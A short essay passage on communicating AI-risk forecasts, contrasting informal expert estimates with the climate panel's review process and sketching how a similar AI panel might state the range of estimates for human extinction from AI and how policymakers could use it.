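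AI forecasters could easily state likelihood and confidence separately, for example by using Lohn's numerical pair of belief and plausibility. The authority of the climate panel's judgements would be harder to copy. The panel assesses a shared literature, shows how it reached each rating, and answers thousands of reviewer comments, while a researcher replying to a colleague on X has done none of this. A similar panel for AI might write that it can't rule out human extinction from AI this century, that informed estimates range from about 0.1% to over 25%, and that the evidence is mostly argument. A minister could cite that to justify hearings, testing and reporting rules, but would need further justification to ban anything.
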